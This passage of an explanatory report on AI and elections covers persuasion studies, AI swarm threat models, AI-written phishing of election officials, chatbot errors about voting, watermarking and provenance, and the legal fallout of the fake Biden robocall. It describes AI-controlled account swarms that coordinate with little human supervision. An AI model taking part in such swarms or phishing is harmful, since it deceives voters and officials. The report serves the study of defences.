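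These effects are large by the standards of political advertising, but they were measured in people who had agreed to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot. A propagandist would have to get voters to start the conversation. A voter who moves four points on a 100-point scale will usually still vote the same way. Nobody has shown that AI persuasion of this kind changed the result of an election.

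Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues argued in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (*Science*, January 2026) that AI might eventually help distribute propaganda as well as write it. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep consistent identities, remember earlier exchanges and coordinate with little human supervision. Such accounts could join online communities, learn what members respond to and slowly build a following. Until now, people have had to do that work, and Musser did not include its cost. The paper warns about what current technology makes possible and does not measure any effect on voters. A swarm would need thousands of accounts that the platforms failed to remove.

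### Threats to election offices

The Brennan Center also warned about threats to election officials. Attackers could use AI to write convincing phishing emails, which trick someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. People could also use it to flood election offices with public records requests, and activists could use it to challenge the eligibility of thousands of voters at once. All three tactics existed before generative AI.

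In 2016, Russian military intelligence sent phishing emails to more than 120 accounts belonging to Florida election officials, and the FBI believed it got into at least one county's network. Language models seem to be good at writing such emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fred Heiding and colleagues sent test messages to 101 people. Emails that AI had researched and written got 54 per cent of recipients to click the link, the same rate as emails by human experts. The rate for ordinary spam was 12 per cent. There is no well-documented case of an AI-written email leading to a breach of an election office in 2024, though victims would have had trouble telling who or what wrote the email.

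In the summer of 2022, election offices in many states received a wave of near-identical records requests after Mike Lindell, a businessman allied with Trump, urged his followers to send them. Officials can answer identical requests with one standard reply. If AI worded each request differently, staff would have to read them all and could not easily pick out the fakes. Goldstein and colleagues described a field experiment in which researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics, with no detectable difference on others. This supports the claim that AI can write convincing messages to officials, but there is little sign that anyone used it to flood election offices in 2024.

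Mass challenges to voter registrations are a real problem, but AI has played only a small part in them so far. In Georgia, a 2021 law lets one person challenge any number of voters. ProPublica's *Close to 100,000 Voter Registrations Were Challenged in Georgia* (2023) reports that six activists were behind about 89,000 of the nearly 100,000 challenges there. Some activists later used a program called EagleAI, which, despite its name, mainly compares voter rolls with other public records. Ordinary software can do the same, and can just as easily confuse two people who share a name.

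### Chatbots' wrong answers about voting

There is far more evidence for the Brennan Center's warning that chatbots would misinform voters by accident. In *Seeking Reliable Election Information? Don't Trust AI* (2024), Julia Angwin, Alondra Nelson and Rina Palta had election officials and other experts rate answers from five leading models, and the raters judged about half of them inaccurate.

Later tests of ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries, reported in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), were more encouraging about accuracy. In autumn 2025, 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 per cent of Google's contained a factual error. In a second round early in 2026, which covered three states instead of six, the researchers found no errors in 402 responses. Many of those responses were incomplete, however. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9 per cent of its answers about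 who was running for governor, and mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4 per cent of all its responses.

Tests closer to the November 2026 midterms had worse results. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes how seven AI platforms answered researchers' questions about 63 competitive races. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. In all, 5.9 per cent of the answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer 32 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English.

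ChatGPT's record may not have worsened between the two studies. Gardner's researchers drew questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and counted outdated answers along with false ones, while States United used its own list of questions about fewer states. The large differences between platforms in October still suggest that many of the errors were avoidable.

AI companies have tried to fix the problem with better data. Anthropic planned in October to give Claude state-by-state voting information from the organisation Democracy Works, according to 710 WOR's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026), so some answers in Gardner's sample may predate that change. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026), *Washington Post* journalists Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the country. They found significant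 errors, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both had partnerships to supply voting information. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude named local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. No one has counted how many of them missed a deadline or stayed home because of a wrong answer. Many of the errors in the voter guides came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated. Mass-produced text can therefore reach voters through a chatbot they already use, without fake accounts to spread it.

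## What the researchers asked for and what was done

To use a language model for propaganda, someone needs a capable model, access to it, a way to spread the text, and an audience that will believe it. Goldstein and colleagues grouped possible remedies by which of these four each would disrupt. They judged each remedy on whether it was technically possible, whether the people involved would agree to it, what harm it might do and how much it would help. None did well on all four criteria. They surveyed the options without endorsing any, whereas the Brennan Center and Farid made specific requests.

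### Building models and controlling access

In 2023 the Brennan Center asked developers to build filters against election falsehoods and keep refining them. The same false stories, such as those about discarded mail ballots, recur across elections, so a model's training data already contains many of them. The Center also suggested that lawmakers consider requiring companies to prove their products safe before release.

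Goldstein and colleagues doubted that more truthful models would solve the problem. Successful propaganda usually starts from something true, and a model that kept to the facts could still write a slanted article, perhaps a more persuasive one. They also considered restricting the collection of training data and the sale of AI chips. These restrictions would burden many legitimate users, and governments, which are often the most effective propagandists, would be best able to evade them.

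A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can also vet customers, cap how much each one generates and refuse certain requests. The Brennan Center wanted limits like these to make mass production harder. But a strict company risks losing customers to a lax one, and propagandists can also switch companies or download a model and remove its safeguards. The Center acknowledged this but expected huge numbers of people to keep using the companies' own apps. That is a good reason to use filters against casual misuse, though they would do little to stop a foreign intelligence agency.

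### Provenance, watermarks and detection

In The Cairo Review, Farid called for every AI service to follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes software companies, camera makers and publishers. Under this standard, a camera or image generator attaches a record of when and how it made a file. It also calculates a short code from the file's contents and cryptographically signs both the record and the code. If someone later changes the file without updating the record, the code no longer matches the file.

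This provenance data is easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot. Its absence doesn't prove that a file is fake, because most genuine files never had any. A picture with valid data can still mislead, since a photographer can stage a scene and shoot it with a camera that records provenance.

A watermark is a pattern in the picture or sound itself that software can detect but people can't notice. It can survive a screenshot, though heavy editing may destroy it. Farid wants AI services to use both methods and to keep a digital fingerprint of each file, so that they can recognise a copy even after someone has removed the attached record. All of this works only if the tool's maker cooperates.

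Text is harder to trace because people can copy it from one file to another without its provenance data. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to watermark the words themselves. Before the model picks each word, software uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into two groups and nudges the model towards one of them. If the groups are equal in size, a human writer would choose a favoured word about half the time.

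Suppose the watermarked model chooses a favoured word 70 per cent of the time. A 200-word article would then contain about 140 favoured words, compared with about 100 by chance. Fewer than one in ten million human-written articles of that length would contain so many. A 20-word post would contain about 14, compared with about 10 by chance, and roughly one in 17 human-written posts would contain at least that many. The watermark could therefore identify an article but not a single post, which is why Goldstein and colleagues thought investigators would need large batches of text.

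Analysts can detect fakes after the fact without the toolmaker's help by looking for traces of manipulation, such as inconsistent lighting or lip movements that don't match the sounds. Farid considers these techniques useful for establishing what happened but too slow for the billions of files people upload each day. Errors are also a problem at that scale. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine files, for example, would flag ten million of every billion genuine files it checked.

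California's 2024 AI Transparency Act came close to what Farid wanted. It requires large AI providers to embed hidden provenance information in the images, video and audio their systems generate, but not in text, and to offer a free tool for checking it. Legislators later moved the start date to August 2, 2026.

### Distribution and official messages

The Brennan Center asked platforms to label deepfakes that could influence elections, remove coordinated bots and give election officials' accounts a distinctive icon. Norden suggested that the government create verified handles for election offices, as Germany had done for some of its agencies, and that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) test ways to authenticate official documents. Marking official messages has a practical advantage over detection because it doesn't require finding every fake, but voters still have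 to know about the mark and look for it.

Goldstein and colleagues proposed that AI companies counter propaganda posted in bulk by storing what their models write and checking it against suspicious posts that platforms send them. This could expose a whole network of accounts, but exact matching would fail if the text were reworded, and the check would miss encrypted messages. Platforms could also make users prove they are human, but a well-funded operation could hire people to pass the test, and a fake account that passed might look more trustworthy than before.

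Farid wanted responsibility to extend beyond social media to the advertisers, payment companies and hosting services that keep harmful sites in business. The Brennan Center concentrated on political advertising and asked for wider disclosure of who pays for online ads, including posts by paid influencers. Norden wanted campaigns to label substantially misleading AI depictions of candidates and events.

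### What viewers can do

Farid says an ordinary viewer can do "very little" to spot a deepfake. The usual clues, such as a hand with seven fingers or mismatched earrings, disappear as the tools improve, and people who rely on these clues gain false confidence. He would rather have schools teach children where to find reliable news.

Goldstein and colleagues also supported media literacy but warned that people who learn that any account might be a bot can use that as an excuse to dismiss opinions they dislike. The team suggested AI tools that would show readers the context of a claim and find better sources, although readers might choose tools that confirm what they already think.

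If demand limits how much misinformation people consume, as Simon and Altay argue, measures against AI tools miss the main cause. Goldstein and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument. They called supply-side measures "only partial solutions" and explained that demand persists because checking facts takes effort, while sharing a false story can be entertaining and win approval from friends. But controls on supply make most sense for deception that reaches people who weren't looking for it, as the fake Biden call did.

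### The Munich accord

The companies' main response came on February 16, 2024, when the Munich Security Conference's *The launch of the AI Elections Accord* (2024) announced a joint pledge to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The signatories, who eventually numbered 27, included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. They made eight commitments, covering watermarks and similar tools, risk assessment, detection, labelling, cooperation, transparency, work with outside experts and public education.

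The Brennan Center welcomed the accord but criticised it for being vague and voluntary and for not requiring progress reports. A year later, its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what the companies had reported. About 85 per cent of them had given information to Senator Mark Warner, who had written to them in May 2024. Fewer than half had sent an update to the accord's website, and only 12 answered the Center's questions. On average, the reports addressed about two-thirds of the commitments.

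The companies' accounts also varied in quality. Google gave details, including €25 million for a fact-checking fund, while X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" without describing what they did. Adobe, which makes the Firefly image generator, considered existing detection technology ineffective and relied on provenance, according to the Brennan Center's score sheets (2025).

The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) audited what companies reported rather than how well they performed. The researchers explained in the methods appendix that they had accepted the companies' statements as true. A company with a poor report would therefore have scored badly even if its safeguards were strong, and a detailed report might have earned a good score despite weak safeguards.

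The accord covered only 2024, and some protections have weakened since. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users add corrective notes, as X already did. Before the 2024 vote, Google and Meta had introduced rules that make advertisers responsible for disclosing their own use of realistic AI content in political ads. Most of the AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had listed by September 2026 carried no disclaimer.

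### The robocall rules and Steven Kramer

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, acted within weeks of the New Hampshire robocall. On February 8 the FCC (2024) announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. As JD Supra explained, the ruling only applied existing restrictions to these voices, although the announcement's headline called them illegal in robocalls. Callers can still use an AI voice with the recipient's consent, and political groups can make some automated calls to landlines without it.

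That May, the FCC (2024) proposed fining Kramer $6 million for spoofing, or disguising the number that appears on caller ID. It imposed the fine in September, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). WBUR (2024) reported that the carrier, Lingo Telecom, settled for $1 million after the agency initially sought $2 million.

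In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges, Ramer reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Kramer admitted arranging the call but said he had wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had not approved it. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, since the message did not include Biden's name and Biden was not on the ballot.

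Voters and the League of Women Voters had more success with a civil suit. That November a federal court found violations of the Voting Rights Act, the telephone law and two state laws. It banned Kramer from making similar calls nationwide and awarded three voters $7,500 each. The League called the ruling a critical precedent, but the judge decided the case without hearing a defence because Kramer never appeared in court. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

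The companies involved were easier to hold to account than a consultant who ignores the courts, because a phone company needs regulators' goodwill to stay in business. The companies agreed to a compliance plan meant to stop them carrying intimidating election messages, Democracy Docket reports. Kramer's chances of resisting the FCC fine may also have shrunk in June 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld the agency's system of fines in a case about AT&T and Verizon (Birle, 2026, *Supreme Court upholds FCC's ability to penalize AT&T and Verizon*).

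By then the FCC was moving towards looser rules. The Brennan Center's *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025) had urged it to finish a 2024 proposal for stronger consent rules on AI calls. In 2026 the agency instead considered a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political callers ring mobile phones with recorded or AI voices without consent. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reported the group's argument that this would help campaigns reach more voters, including in other languages. Callers would have to let people opt out and could ring each person no more than three times in 30 days.

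Opponents feared a wave of misleading calls just before the midterms. The change would also allow live conversations with AI callers, and Panditharatne warned that these callers could make false promises about a candidate. Existing laws against voter intimidation would still apply, but campaigns would lose a strong financial reason to be careful. In an earlier case that didn't involve AI, the FCC had used the telephone law to fine two men about $5.1 million for calls that discouraged voting by mail. The Club for Growth's request was still pending on October 20, two weeks before the election, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

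### Other federal action

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, declined in September 2024 to write new rules on AI. It issued an interpretation confirming that the existing ban on fraudulently impersonating another candidate applies whatever the technology. That ban mainly restricts candidates and people working for them, so an independent group can release a deepfake attack ad without clearly breaking it. Such groups paid for several of the most notorious ads of 2026. In May 2025, the FEC lost the quorum it needs to make rules.

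CISA published guidance on generative AI for election officials in January 2024, much as the Brennan Center had asked. A year later the Trump administration put some of the agency's election staff on leave and ended funding for a centre that shared security warnings among election offices. It also disbanded the FBI task force on foreign influence. The Brennan Center had also wanted a lead agency for AI in elections. President Biden's 2023 executive order coordinated AI policy across the government but did not create a lead agency for elections, and Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office. Bills in Congress to label or ban deceptive AI election material did not pass before the 2024 vote.

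### State laws and free speech

States went further, and 28 had laws on political deepfakes by the end of 2025. Most required a label, while a few banned some deceptive fakes close to an election.

Ari Cohn, a free-speech lawyer then at the think tank TechFreedom, argued against such restrictions before a Senate committee in September 2023, and McIsaac has raised similar concerns. The First Amendment protects much false speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, partly because other people could expose the lie. Politicians who write rules against deceptive speech may also be tempted to use them against their critics. Satire could be affected too, since it often depends on making someone appear to say something absurd.

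California's laws ran into this problem. Christopher Kohls, who had used a clone of Harris's voice in a parody campaign ad, challenged a 2024 ban on deceptive election content. Judge John Mendez suspended most of the ban that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. The same month, he ruled that a second law, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

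Minnesota's law has survived longer. It makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes near an election with the intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, asked a court to suspend it. In January 2025 the judge refused, because Kohls labelled his videos as parody and Franson had waited too long to sue, and an appeals court agreed. Neither court decided whether the law was constitutional. The judge also threw out testimony for the state from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford expert on deception, because it cited nonexistent articles generated by an AI tool. X filed its own challenge to the law in April 2025.

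The Brennan Center answered the free-speech objection by proposing a narrow ban. Panditharatne and colleagues would prohibit deepfakes with a strong potential to suppress votes, such as a fake video of a closed polling place, if someone knowingly spreads one within 60 days of an election. For other manipulated material in political communications, they mostly wanted disclosure. The narrow ban is easier to defend legally than a broad one, because the Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. It would probably have covered the New Hampshire call, but not the mocking ads about Talarico.

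State laws also face pressure from Washington. In 2025 House Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Attorneys general from 36 states wrote to Congress that November to oppose any similar measure. Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Farid applauds the states' efforts but thinks a patchwork of local laws can't govern the internet.

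### Did the precautions work?

Panditharatne and colleagues accepted that the worst scenarios of 2024 "did not come to pass". Precautions may have helped. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the election. But many of those users may have wanted a harmless joke, and others could have turned to a less restrictive tool. The known cases also include no other American robocall like Kramer's. The penalties may have deterred imitators, or few people may have wanted to try.

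Other explanations are at least as plausible. According to the Atlantic Council, Microsoft's threat analysts reported in August 2024 that many foreign operators had gone back to simple edits and false captions because those methods had worked before. Filters on AI tools did nothing to stop such cheap fakes. Cheap fakes were more common than deepfakes, and neither had a proven effect on the result. This suggests that AI safeguards were not the main reason the election escaped serious damage. General precautions, such as officials' rehearsals and public warnings, could have made both kinds of fake less effective.

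Spending on AI political ads soared for the 2026 midterms after some safeguards had weakened, but this doesn't show that the safeguards had been working, because the tools had also improved and most of the ads came from campaigns and groups that could legally run them. A better test would compare states before and after their deepfake laws took effect, using the same method to count fakes in each state. AI companies could also let independent researchers study what users did after a tool refused their request, and platforms could withhold labels from a random sample of harmless AI content to measure the labels' effect. Panditharatne and colleagues want companies to publish how many political deepfakes appear on their services, which would be a start. Nobody collected such figures consistently in 2024, so researchers may never know what effect that year's precautions had.
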